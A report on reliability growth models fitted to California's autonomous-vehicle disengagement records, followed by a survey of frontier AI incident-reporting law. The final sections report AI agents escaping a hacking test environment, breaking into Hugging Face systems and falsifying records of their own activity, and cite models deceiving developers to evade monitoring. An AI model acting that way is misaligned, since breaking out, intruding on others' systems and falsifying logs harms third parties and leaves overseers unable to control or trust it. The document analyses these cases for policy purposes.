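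Goel and Okumoto's 1979 model assumes a finite number of independent faults, each equally likely to cause a failure in a given amount of use. The failure intensity is then b, the rate at which each fault causes failures, times the expected number of faults remaining. Managers like having an estimate of the faults still to find, but the assumption that all faults are equally likely to appear is hard to believe. Real programs contain both common and very rare faults, and after the common ones are gone, the rare ones can keep causing failures for much longer than the formula predicts.

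Musa and Okumoto introduced their alternative in *A Logarithmic Poisson Execution Time Model for Software Reliability Measurement* (1984). It allows for diminishing returns, because the intensity falls exponentially with the expected number of failures so far:

λ = λ₀ e^(−θμ)

Here λ₀ is the initial failure intensity and θ sets how quickly it falls. If θ is 0.02, each additional expected failure and its repair lower the intensity by about 2 percent of its current value. As testing continues, failures become rarer, but their expected total grows without limit.

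The Gompertz curve is S-shaped. Failures arrive slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again. Merkel attributes this pattern to testing that becomes more effective before the faults begin to run out. The parameter a is the number of failures that testing would eventually reveal, and failures arrive fastest when the count reaches about 37 percent of a. The basic curve starts not at zero but at a × k failures, where k is another parameter, so Hong and colleagues subtract that starting value.

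### Where the miles enter

In these formulas, t should measure exposure rather than calendar time. Programmers have used processor time or the number of tests run. Merkel used miles driven, partly because companies tested irregularly in the early years and calendar time would have counted busy and idle days equally.

Hong and colleagues kept calendar time and brought in the miles by multiplication. For each car on each day,

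intensity = baseline rate per 1,000 miles × thousands of miles driven that day

If the baseline rate is 0.2 disengagements per thousand miles and a car drives 150 miles in a day, its expected number of disengagements that day is 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. A hundred such cars would have about three in total.

If a model measures improvement by miles driven, its baseline rate stops falling when the fleet stops driving. A model based on calendar days can show the rate still falling while the cars are parked, which makes sense if engineers are fixing faults in simulation. The calendar model also needs a figure for planned mileage, because doubling the planned miles doubles the forecast number of disengagements.

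### A worked forecast

Take an invented fleet that follows the Musa-Okumoto model, with λ₀ = 1 failure per 1,000 miles and θ = 0.02. Measure t in thousands of miles. After 100,000 miles,

μ(100) = (1/0.02) × ln(1 + 1 × 0.02 × 100) = 50 × ln 3 ≈ 55 failures

λ(100) = 1 ÷ (1 + 2) ≈ 0.33 failures per 1,000 miles

The intensity has fallen to a third of its starting value. For the next 100,000 miles,

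μ(200) − μ(100) = 50 × ln 5 − 50 × ln 3 ≈ 80.5 − 54.9 ≈ 26 failures

The forecast would be 55 more failures if the average rate so far continued, and 33 if the failure intensity stayed at its current level. The model's forecast of 26 is lower because it includes the improvement expected from repairs that nobody has made yet.

In practice, an analyst has to estimate λ₀ and θ from the record. The standard method, maximum likelihood, picks the values that make the observed failures most probable. For failures at exposures t₁ to tₙ in a test of total length T, the quantity to maximise is

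L = λ(t₁) × λ(t₂) × … × λ(tₙ) × e^(−μ(T))

The intensities raise L when the curve is high where failures occurred, and the last term lowers L when the curve is high everywhere. Least squares instead picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared distances from the observed totals. Merkel used least squares because the monthly mileage didn't give the distance between consecutive disengagements.

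The estimates are quite uncertain. Curves with θ = 0.01 and θ = 0.03 can also pass through 55 failures at 100,000 miles if λ₀ is adjusted to match, but they forecast 35 and 20 failures, respectively, over the next 100,000 miles. With only 55 failures, an analyst often could not rule out either curve.

The choice of model matters even more over long distances. The next table shows three curves that agree exactly at 100,000 miles, where each gives 55 expected failures so far and an intensity of 0.33 failures per 1,000 miles.

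| Model | Forecast for the next 100,000 miles | Forecast for the next 900,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | 22 | 36 |
| Musa-Okumoto | 26 | 97 |
| Power law | 29 | 167 |

The highest short-range forecast is about a third above the lowest, and the highest longer-range forecast is more than four times the lowest. The Gompertz curve has a third parameter, so these two figures don't determine its forecast.

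### Testing a forecast

A model that fits past failures well may still predict future ones badly. Early papers on software reliability, from the 1970s, usually proposed a model and checked its fit to a small dataset, according to Shape of Code's *deep dive looking for good enough reliability models* (2025). In February 2025 Derek Jones, a software researcher, complained on a mailing list that he couldn't find a paper comparing the predicted time to the next failure with the actual time. Bev Littlewood, an emeritus professor of software engineering, replied in *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (2025) that he had published methods for making this comparison about forty years earlier. He agreed that there was still too little published data.

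The simplest way to test a forecast is to hide part of the record. Merkel fitted his curves to the first two-thirds of the monthly data points and compared the extended curves with the remaining third. This gives one result per dataset. Littlewood's methods get more evidence from the same record because the analyst makes a new forecast after every failure, using only the failures up to that point.

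Each such forecast is a set of probabilities for the distance to the next failure. For the invented fleet at 100,000 miles, the forecast gives a 50 percent chance of a failure within about the next 2,090 miles. If the failure comes after 900 miles, the analyst records u = 0.26, because the forecast gave a 26 percent chance of a failure within that distance. After many failures, the values of u show whether the forecasts were calibrated, meaning that events given a 26 percent chance happened about 26 percent of the time.

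A u-plot shows, for each value x between 0 and 1, the fraction of the recorded u values that are no greater than x. Calibrated forecasts produce a line close to the diagonal. If the model was too optimistic, the real gaps were shorter than predicted, so small values of u are too common and the line runs above the diagonal. If the model was too pessimistic, the line runs below it.

A model can have a good u-plot and still forecast badly, as Zhao and colleagues warn. If a model ignored improvement and always predicted the average failure rate, it would predict too few failures early on and too many later, and these errors could cancel in the plot. To compare two models, the analyst can use the prequential likelihood ratio ("prequential" combines "predictive" and "sequential"). After each failure, the analyst divides the probability density that model A gave to the observed gap by the density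 that model B gave to it. The prequential likelihood ratio is the running product of these results.

Suppose model A predicts an average gap of 3,000 miles between failures, model B predicts 6,000, and the next failure comes after 2,000. If both use the usual exponential distribution for gaps, the observed gap is about 1.4 times as likely under A as under B. One failure is weak evidence, but ten in a row like that would raise the ratio to about 37. Zhao and colleagues report that in previous applications, a model that had predicted best for a while sometimes lost its lead as more failures came in. They recommend running several models and checking all of them continually.

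An analyst can also correct a model's consistent errors, which is called recalibration. If 30 percent of past gaps between failures fell in the range to which the model gave a 10 percent probability, the recalibrated forecast gives that range 30 percent. Littlewood considers recalibration one of his neatest ideas, and says that decades of new models improved accuracy only very slightly. Recalibration relies on future errors resembling past ones, so it can't correct for a sudden change in the system.

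Every update might be such a change. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that a falling failure rate doesn't mean each update was an improvement. The forecast just after an update matters most for safety, but it is based only on failures from before the update. If an update to the invented fleet tripled its intensity to 1 per 1,000 miles, the forecast would stay the same until the next failure, typically about 700 miles later. That failure would be weak evidence of a change, because the old forecast gave a one-in-five chance of a gap that short. After 10,000 miles the evidence would be strong, with about ten failures against the three expected, but the cars would already have had the extra failures.

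The National Research Council's panel opposed using growth models for prediction without comprehensive validation, which it expected would regularly show that the models can't predict reliability "past the very near future". Zhao and colleagues think the models can be a practical tool for planning tests when data are plentiful, but not for deciding whether a car is safe enough. These positions are compatible if the plan covers only the next few months. The panel's pessimism about longer forecasts seems right, because three curves with the same past can end up far apart.

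### Overdispersion

In a Poisson process, the variance of a count equals its expected value, so the forecast of 26 failures has a standard deviation of about 5. If the model and its parameters are right, the actual number should fall between about 16 and 36 with 95 percent probability. Real counts often vary more than this, because failures cluster or some cars fail more often than others. Statisticians call the extra variation overdispersion.

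Overdispersion doesn't change the central forecast, but it makes the error bars too narrow. If the true variance is four times the Poisson value, the bars should be twice as wide, and the range for the invented fleet becomes about 6 to 45. An analyst who kept the narrower range could mistake an ordinary bad month of 40 failures for a dangerous new fault. In a u-plot, overdispersion makes the line run above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, because very short and very long gaps are both more common than the model predicts.

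Hong and colleagues use a gamma frailty model to allow for differences between cars. The model multiplies each car's intensity by a random number with mean 1 and variance φ, so some cars have consistently higher intensities than others. If a car's expected count is m, this raises the variance of its count from m to m + φm².

Differences between cars add less uncertainty to a fleet's total failures than shocks that hit every car at once. Suppose φ is 0.12, which puts a typical car's failure rate about a third above or below the average. If 100 cars share the 26 expected failures equally, the differences between them nearly cancel out, and the variance of the total is only 3 percent above the Poisson value. If one random multiplier with the same variance applies to the whole fleet, as it might when every car receives the same flawed update, the variance is about four times the Poisson value.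 Spreading the same expected failures over more cars doesn't reduce that variance, because the multiplier changes every car's failure rate together.

### What a forecast needs

1. A stable definition of failure. Dropping the 69 driver takeovers from Google's first report would cut its failure rate by a fifth without any change to the cars. If a definition changes partway through a record, the analyst needs a period counted both ways or has to start again.

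2. Known exposure. The analyst needs the mileage behind the past failures and, to forecast a number of failures, an estimate of future use.

3. Similar conditions of use. If engineers test a system in the cold, fix what they find and then test it in the heat, the National Research Council notes, its reliability may appear to fall even though it has fewer faults. The same problem arises when customers use a product differently from its testers, since the faults that testers find may not be the ones that customers meet.

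4. Fixes that mostly help. The National Research Council gives this as its main reason for doubting forecasts for software, where corrections sometimes introduce new defects. An occasional bad fix only adds noise, but a major redesign can start a new curve. Caleb King, a statistician at the software company JMP, divided Waymo's disengagement record into about four phases, each beginning when something seemed to have changed.

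5. Enough events. With five failures, the 95 percent confidence interval for a constant rate runs from about a third of the estimate to more than twice the estimate. With 55, it runs from about 25 percent below to 30 percent above. Estimating how fast the rate is falling takes more failures still, and a safer system supplies them more slowly.

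## How well did such forecasts work on California's data?

Growth curves fit most of the California records that statisticians tried them on. The curves also predicted the next stretch of driving tolerably well in the few tests that researchers ran. They would have failed badly in 2021, when Waymo introduced a new series of vehicles and its disengagements became more frequent.

Most of the published work on California's data only fitted past failures, which is easier than predicting new ones because an analyst can choose the curve after seeing the data. Predicting failures over the next few months is easier than predicting how the next software update will affect them.

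### Predicting the withheld months

Twenty companies filed reports for 2017, but Merkel found only two with enough driving to analyse. Waymo had driven more than 1.4 million miles in California since 2014 and Cruise about 141,000 since 2015. No other company had reached 10,000. Merkel plotted each company's disengagements to date against its miles to date, month by month, then fitted two curves by least squares.

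When fitted to the whole record, the Musa-Okumoto curve had a typical error of about 2.5 for both companies. The S-shaped Gompertz curve did worse, with errors of 5.7 for Waymo and 7.6 for Cruise. Merkel then refitted the curves to only the first two-thirds of the months. The Musa-Okumoto curve's error rose only slightly, to 2.9 for Waymo and 2.8 for Cruise. For the Gompertz curve, the fitting software could not find plausible parameters for either company.

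Merkel judged the Musa-Okumoto forecasts broadly consistent with what happened. Waymo's cars disengaged more often than forecast, and Cruise's less often. The 95 percent confidence intervals were wide, especially for Cruise.

This is a fairly weak test. It includes only one forecast for each of two companies, which is too few to show whether the method tends to forecast too high or too low. Merkel also doesn't say whether the error figures cover only the withheld months. If they cover the whole record, they understate the forecast error. Using cumulative totals also makes any curve appear to fit better, because the totals change smoothly even when the monthly counts vary sharply.

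The withheld third of the months also contained different shares of each company's driving. Waymo was moving much of its road testing to Arizona, so it drove relatively few California miles in those months, and the curve had little opportunity to diverge from the data. Cruise was driving more than before, which made its test harder. Fixes that Waymo developed in Arizona or in simulation presumably reached its California cars as well, although the California mileage did not reflect that work.

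### Predicting the next disengagement

Zhao and colleagues made many more forecasts from Waymo's record, using 51 months of data with 528 disengagements. After each disengagement, they used the earlier ones to predict how far the fleet would drive before the next. Their software included eight growth models, and they showed results for five.

Of the five models, Goel-Okumoto predicted longer gaps than the others, while two that Littlewood had helped to develop predicted shorter ones. The u-plots, which compare predicted probabilities with actual results, showed that most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Musa-Okumoto was the best calibrated.

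Recalibration, which corrects a model for its past errors, removed most of the bias and brought the forecasts closer together. It did not help Musa-Okumoto, whose forecasts became slightly more pessimistic. The recalibrated Goel-Okumoto forecasts still differed from those of the other four models and, after the 400th disengagement, were generally less accurate. A likely reason is that Goel-Okumoto treats all faults as equally troublesome.

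At the end of the record, the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles, meaning an even chance of one within that distance. If the gaps between disengagements follow the usual exponential distribution, the average gap would be about 10,000 to 11,500 miles. Waymo averaged one disengagement every 12,100 miles between December 2017 and November 2019. This is encouraging, but it is only a rough check because that period may overlap with the record used for the forecast.

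The main weakness of this test is that it used simulated distances between disengagements. Waymo's data gave only monthly totals, but the software needed the distance between each disengagement and the next, so Zhao and colleagues placed each month's disengagements at random points within that month's mileage. They repeated the procedure to check whether the results depended on the random draw.

Repeating the draws can't correct for an assumption they all share. If one fault had caused six disengagements in an afternoon, the procedure would have spread them across the month. A record of 51 months has only 50 boundaries between months, so at least 477 of the 527 gaps began and ended within a single month. The test therefore shows mainly that the models could follow changes in Waymo's monthly rate. It provides little evidence about whether they could predict individual gaps, and they would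 probably have scored worse on the real ones.

Merkel had a similar difficulty and proposed a simple remedy: companies could report the fleet's cumulative mileage at each disengagement.

### Fitting four companies' records

Hong and colleagues had exact dates to work with. They analysed the two years from December 2017 to November 2019. Of the 34 companies that reported disengagements in that period, they chose the four that had tested most extensively.

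| Company | Cars | Disengagements | Autonomous miles | Per 1,000 miles | Best standard curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 224 | 2,710,136 | 0.083 | Gompertz |
| Cruise | 304 | 154 | 1,278,661 | 0.120 | Gompertz |
| Pony AI | 23 | 43 | 190,871 | 0.225 | Weibull |
| Zoox | 32 | 58 | 97,780 | 0.593 | Musa-Okumoto |

The Weibull curve here is Goel-Okumoto with an extra parameter that lets the failure rate rise before it falls. Hong and colleagues ranked the curves by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that falls as the fit improves and rises with each extra parameter, so lower is better. Statisticians usually give little weight to differences of less than about 2.

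By that standard, no curve was clearly the best for Waymo. The Gompertz curve scored 2,769.70 and Musa-Okumoto 2,769.78. The evidence for Gompertz was stronger at Cruise, where it led Musa-Okumoto by almost 4 points. Merkel could not get a usable Gompertz forecast for either company, but Merkel started from the beginning of each company's testing and measured progress in miles, while Hong and colleagues started in December 2017 and measured it in days. Since the best curve can depend on where the record starts and how the analyst measures progress, neither result is good evidence of a general law for self-driving software.

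Hong and colleagues also fitted a spline, a flexible curve made of short pieces joined smoothly. It beat the best standard curve by 13 points for Waymo and 19 for Pony AI, so the standard curves missed real changes in those companies' disengagement rates. The difference was little more than a point for Cruise and Zoox. A spline can describe a complicated past well, but it is poor for forecasting because nothing in the method determines how the curve should continue after the last observation.

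Pony AI's record was the hardest to fit. In roughly the first 200 days, all its disengagements came from two cars that each drove only about 10 miles a day. The fitted failure rate fell from around 10 per 1,000 miles to near 0.1, so the average of 0.225 describes neither the beginning nor the end. All three standard curves differed clearly from the observed number of disengagements. The uncertainty was also large because weighting those two cars slightly more or less changed the result considerably.

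Zoox showed no improvement. The best Musa-Okumoto fit to its data was a constant rate of about 0.6 disengagements per 1,000 miles, which the model gives when repairs have no effect.

Hong and colleagues did not hold back any months of data to test a forecast. They did run simulations to check their confidence bands, and found that the bands were too narrow for small fleets and became more accurate above about 200 cars, a fleet size that only Cruise reached.

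### Had Waymo stopped improving?

Hong and colleagues concluded that Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI had all become more reliable over the two years. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, reached a more cautious conclusion about Waymo from the same data. They added up each company's disengagements and miles by month and fitted a simple trend:

expected disengagements in month t = miles in month t × e^(α + βt)

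Here α sets the starting rate, and β determines how quickly it changes. If β is −0.07, the disengagement rate falls by about 7 percent a month.

They also measured overdispersion. A dispersion of 1 means the monthly counts varied as much as a Poisson process would, and 2 means they had twice that variance. The last column below shows the 95 percent range for the monthly trend, compounded over 24 months.

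| Company | Estimated change per month | Dispersion | Range for the change over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | 2.03 | from a 72% fall to a 28% rise |
| Cruise | −7.0% | 1.09 | from a 90% fall to a 69% fall |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | 2.99 | from a 99% fall to a 78% fall |
| Zoox | +0.8% | 1.12 | from a 59% fall to more than a tripling |

Cruise and Pony AI therefore still showed improvement, though Pony AI's trend depends heavily on its two early cars. Zoox's range is so wide that its data are compatible with either rapid progress or serious decline. For Waymo, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from zero. They recommended that managers of such a programme keep monitoring rather than report progress.

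The two studies of Waymo differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both estimated a fall, but Hong and colleagues described the trend of the best-fitting curve, while Pan and colleagues tested whether chance could have produced an apparent decline. Before Pan and colleagues allowed for overdispersion, the estimated trend was 1.9 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96 for statistical significance. Allowing for overdispersion reduced that ratio to 1.3.

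With the parameters that Hong and colleagues published, Waymo's fitted rate starts at about 0.076 per 1,000 miles, rises to 0.094 after about 240 days and then drops to 0.056. The decline is about 40 percent if measured from the peak, but about 26 percent if measured from the start. Pan and colleagues' formula allows only a steady rise or fall, so it averages over the early increase.

Waymo's data were overdispersed, even though Hong and colleagues found almost no difference in disengagement rates between one Waymo car and another. These findings could both be true if the extra variation came from the whole fleet doing better in some months and worse in others. Pan and colleagues mention route mix, changes in the fleet and clustered months as possible causes, but their method widens the error bars without identifying which is responsible.

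Waymo's longer-term progress is still fairly clear. Its disengagement rate fell from 0.80 per 1,000 miles in its first report to about a tenth of that in 2018 and 2019. But those two years were too short a period to show whether the rate was still falling, even with 224 disengagements over 2.7 million miles.

### The new vehicles of 2021

King, who co-wrote the four-company study, later followed Waymo's monthly counts up to 2022. He fitted a power law that could change at one point, which the software placed in 2021. The whole fleet had a disengagement about every five days just before the change and about every day and a half afterwards.

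King found a possible explanation in the vehicle identification numbers. Around 2021 Waymo introduced a new series of cars, which had many disengagements that the company attributed to "software discrepancies". The older series had hardly any such disengagements in the data King could trace to individual cars. King thought the new cars probably had new software with early bugs, though he noted that Waymo might instead have changed how it categorised causes. By late 2022 the new cars appeared to be improving.

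King's analysis used calendar time, which exaggerates the deterioration if Waymo was also driving more, as it probably was. JMP's *Exploring Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 conference talk, plots Waymo's monthly test mileage, which fell sharply in 2020 and recovered to a peak in 2021 and 2022. King had checked mileage but left it out because it correlated only weakly with monthly disengagements. That reason is questionable, since disengagements can only happen while cars are driving.

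Even so, more driving can't explain why a growth forecast would have failed. Hong and colleagues did not extend their Gompertz curve for Waymo, but if an analyst had, it would have given about 0.018 disengagements per 1,000 miles for the year to November 2021. At King's pace of one disengagement every day and a half, Waymo would have had about 240 in a year. It would have had to drive more than 13 million test miles to have that many at the forecast rate. All the companies in California together drove about 9.07 million in the year to November 2023, a record at the time, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles* (2024).

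A forecast of no improvement would probably have done much better than the growth curve, which assumed that past improvement would continue. At Waymo's average rate for 2018 and 2019, 240 disengagements correspond to about 2.9 million miles, roughly twice what it drove in either year.

*Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers* (Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025) examined Waymo cars that entered service between December 2020 and November 2021. The cars' software disengagements became more frequent at first, then fell markedly after about six months. A power law can only rise or only fall, so it fitted the data badly, and the researchers concluded that they could not use it for forecasting.

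They suggested that curves that rise and then fall would suit the data better, but they did not fit one. The Gompertz curve can also take that shape. But a better formula would have helped most after the peak. While failures are still increasing, many curves with very different peaks fit the data about equally well, and that is when the company most needs a forecast.

Jäger and colleagues also had no data on software versions, so they had to assume that all the cars in their sample ran the same version and received any updates together. With version data, they could have selected a comparable group of cars for prediction.

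The results for perception failures, in which the car does not detect objects accurately, were less encouraging. After about 100 days, these disengagements settled at roughly one per car every four years. Measured by distance, they became more frequent among cars that had driven more than 18,000 miles. An overall disengagement rate can therefore fall while one type of failure stays the same or gets worse.

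The 2025 JMP talk applied the power law to Waymo's collisions and found a change in August 2022, with an exponent of 2.09 before and 1.17 after. Any exponent above 1 means that the monthly number of collisions is rising. When the speaker divided the record into nine phases, the number was rising in seven of them. The growth model did not include mileage, so these results don't show whether Waymo's cars were crashing more often per mile.

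Published growth analyses of disengagements appear to use no data from after November 2022. U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports, but to identify the current limitations of automated vehicles. *Planning Reliability Assurance Tests for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) used the 2017–2019 data to work out how much testing a company should do. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) gave other researchers a cleaned version of the same four-company data, which is convenient but also encourages them to keep using it. The data cover two years and about 4.3 million miles, less than half of what companies drove in the year to November 2023. Anyone with the later filings could now test the older models on data from years after those models were developed.

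### Forecasting the effect of the next update

According to Zhao and colleagues, a growth model can't show that a software update is harmful until the new version starts to fail. Waymo's new vehicles are an extreme example of this problem.

The problem remains even when a model has a good forecasting record. Suppose a model has made 500 well-calibrated forecasts, and an engineer then installs an update that makes the car ten times as likely to fail. The 501st forecast will be just as confident as the earlier ones.

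The history of updates could also be evidence about the next one. If 50 updates had gone out and none had made the cars worse, the next one would probably be safe, but at 95 percent confidence the chance of harm per update could still be as high as about 6 percent. This estimate also assumes that the next update resembles the previous ones, which would not have been true of a new vehicle series. Nobody outside the companies could do this calculation with California's data, because the reports did not include software versions.

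How long a harmful update would go unnoticed depends on how much the fleet drives. Waymo's test cars averaged about 3,700 miles a day in 2018 and 2019. If an update had tripled their disengagement rate, they would have had about 13 disengagements in the next two weeks instead of the expected 4, and Waymo's engineers could have noticed the increase quickly. Pony AI's cars averaged about 260 miles a day. If their rate had tripled from 0.1 per 1,000 miles, they would have had about one disengagement in two weeks, too few to distinguish the increase from chance.

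Outsiders would have learned of the problem much later in either case, because California published the reports once a year. A public forecast might have missed several updates before anyone could check it.

Zhao and colleagues argue that as the software improves, test drivers are likely to trust it more and pay less attention, which makes them less able to take over when they need to. An update could therefore reduce disengagements partly because drivers miss more dangerous situations, a reduction that a growth model would count as improvement.

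Zhao and colleagues think that growth models could support safety decisions only with separate evidence that each update made the car more reliable. They suggest testing new versions in simulators before release, building libraries of tests that check whether old faults have returned, and possibly restricting how the machine-learning parts of the car are trained. They are not sure a convincing argument of this kind is feasible.

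## What must frontier AI developers report today?

Statisticians could fit curves to California's disengagement data because companies had to report both their failures and their miles. Frontier AI developers have no such duty. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to report a narrow class of severe events, which the law calls critical safety incidents, but not how much their models are used. New York and Illinois will apply almost the same definition of these incidents from the start of 2027. The European Union's rules cover some less severe events, but lawyers disagree about which ones.

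### Who must report under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that total.

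Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state summaries of any assessments they make of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

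A developer has to report an incident only if it involves a frontier model. The law encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. The weights mentioned in the table are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's outputs.

| What happens | What else must be true |
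|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury results |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury results |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Harm results |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring | It happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

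The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
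- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information already publicly available elsewhere in much the same form.

These thresholds are uneven. If a developer loses control of a model and someone breaks an arm as a result, the developer must report it. If a model helps someone make a chemical weapon that seriously injures 50 people, the incident falls one person short of the catastrophe threshold. A $900 million cyberattack that a model carried out on its own would also fall short if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer.

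Only SB 53's deception category covers events that have harmed nobody, so it comes closest to collecting precursors, the less serious events that may share causes with severe ones. But the developer has to judge whether the deception demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe, much as self-driving companies had to judge which takeovers safety had required. This judgment is harder for AI developers, because a test driver could at least see the hazard, such as a cyclist, that prompted the takeover.

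The exemption for tests is reasonable, since developers would otherwise have to report every successful attempt to provoke deception. But it also excludes the setting in which developers know their exposure best, because they can count their test runs exactly.

### What a report contains and who sees it

A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates California's disaster response. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

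Both deadlines run from discovery. A company that doesn't notice an incident for three months, then reports it two weeks after noticing, has met the deadline. In California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Newsom described AI agents that had worked to hack other companies, "in some instances undetected for months".

The report has to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of the model. A company could fit all of this into one paragraph. The report doesn't have to include the model's version, the number of people using it or the number of tasks it had carried out. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to.

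Members of the public can also report incidents. The office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. AB 3061, the vetoed self-driving bill, would have created a similar channel.

The reports are confidential because *California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's public database of AI laws, exempts them from the state's Public Records Act. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's Attorney General may share them with the Governor, the Legislature, the federal government or other state agencies after considering the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

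From 1 January 2027, the office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated" information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law therefore did not require a public count of incidents during 2026. The first count may be very low. By the end of November 2026, no AI "breakout" had clearly met the definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), a comparison of reporting rules for the Center for European Policy Analysis. The paper uses "breakout" for cases in which AI agents left a test environment or broke into outside systems.

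Even with a higher count, aggregation would limit what a statistician could do. Among the four self-driving companies that Hong and colleagues studied, Cruise improved over two years and Zoox did not. A combined total would have hidden that difference, and an anonymised total for AI developers would hide similar differences between them.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027. According to Fischer and Presta, both laws shorten the 15-day deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition of a critical safety incident.

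New York's shorter deadline will help officials respond to an emergency, but it will add almost nothing to the data. Getting each report twelve days sooner makes little difference to a forecaster studying a year of incidents, and an event too minor to report in California will usually be too minor to report in New York.

One serious incident could now produce a report in each of the three states. Adding up the states' totals would then count it three times, unless the states shared enough detail to match the reports. They might be able to share it without new laws. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

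Some reports might never reach the states. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), a law firm's client briefing, explains that all three laws let developers meet certain state duties by following a substantially equivalent federal standard. California's Office of Emergency Services would first have to designate that standard by regulation. Under SB 53, the standard need not require any report to California. The state could then lose part of its record, although the federal government might gain a more complete one.

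Other states, including Michigan and Massachusetts, are considering frontier AI bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes an emerging consensus among such bills, but the consensus is about publishing safety frameworks.

### "Serious incidents" in the European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track, document and report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, an analysis by Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, sets out the definition. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

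- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The EU threshold for harm to health is far lower than SB 53's catastrophe threshold, because serious harm to one person is enough. But the EU definition may cover fewer kinds of property, because it appears to mean only physical objects, while SB 53 also counts intangible property. Data stolen or destroyed in a cyberattack might therefore not count as harm to property in the EU.

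LawAI traces the problem to how the EU wrote the law. The first draft covered AI systems with a specific purpose, such as screening job applicants. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the EU added rules for general-purpose models but kept the old definition of a serious incident.

The Commission has tried to fix this through guidance. Its guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model, including a model copying its own weights out of a secure environment. The code of practice for general-purpose models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, has a similar provision and covers breaches to which a model contributed indirectly. Neither document is binding, though the Commission enforces these rules and has said it will follow its own guidelines.

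The Act also applies only to models that a company has placed on the EU market. It is less certain whether the Act covers models that a company is still developing or uses only internally. SB 53 explicitly covers frontier models in internal use and requires each report to indicate whether the incident involved such use.

### Federal rules

According to Fischer and Presta, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report breakouts. Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when Morrison Foerster published its briefing in September 2026. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that in October a new White House task force told AI developers to disclose incidents immediately and put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a disclosure process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary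 practices for handling incidents.

A federal framework proposed earlier in the year borrowed California's term "critical safety incident". In comments on the framework, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compared the term to the language of a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, there was still no settled definition of the incidents companies had to report. A similar delay for AI would leave a national record without the stable definition that reliability growth models depend on.

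### The Hugging Face incident

LawAI recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article in the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

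The officials' reading follows from the definition. Nobody died or was injured, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control. The catastrophe category would have required more than $1 billion in damage. The deception category is harder to rule out. According to LawAI, some of the agents falsified records of their own activity. The exemption for tests designed to elicit deception may not have applied, because the evaluation measured hacking skills. But for the category to apply, OpenAI would also have had to conclude that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

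The law also may not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that was mainly responsible for the breach. LawAI notes that public information doesn't establish whether the model's training passed the law's threshold of 10^26 operations.

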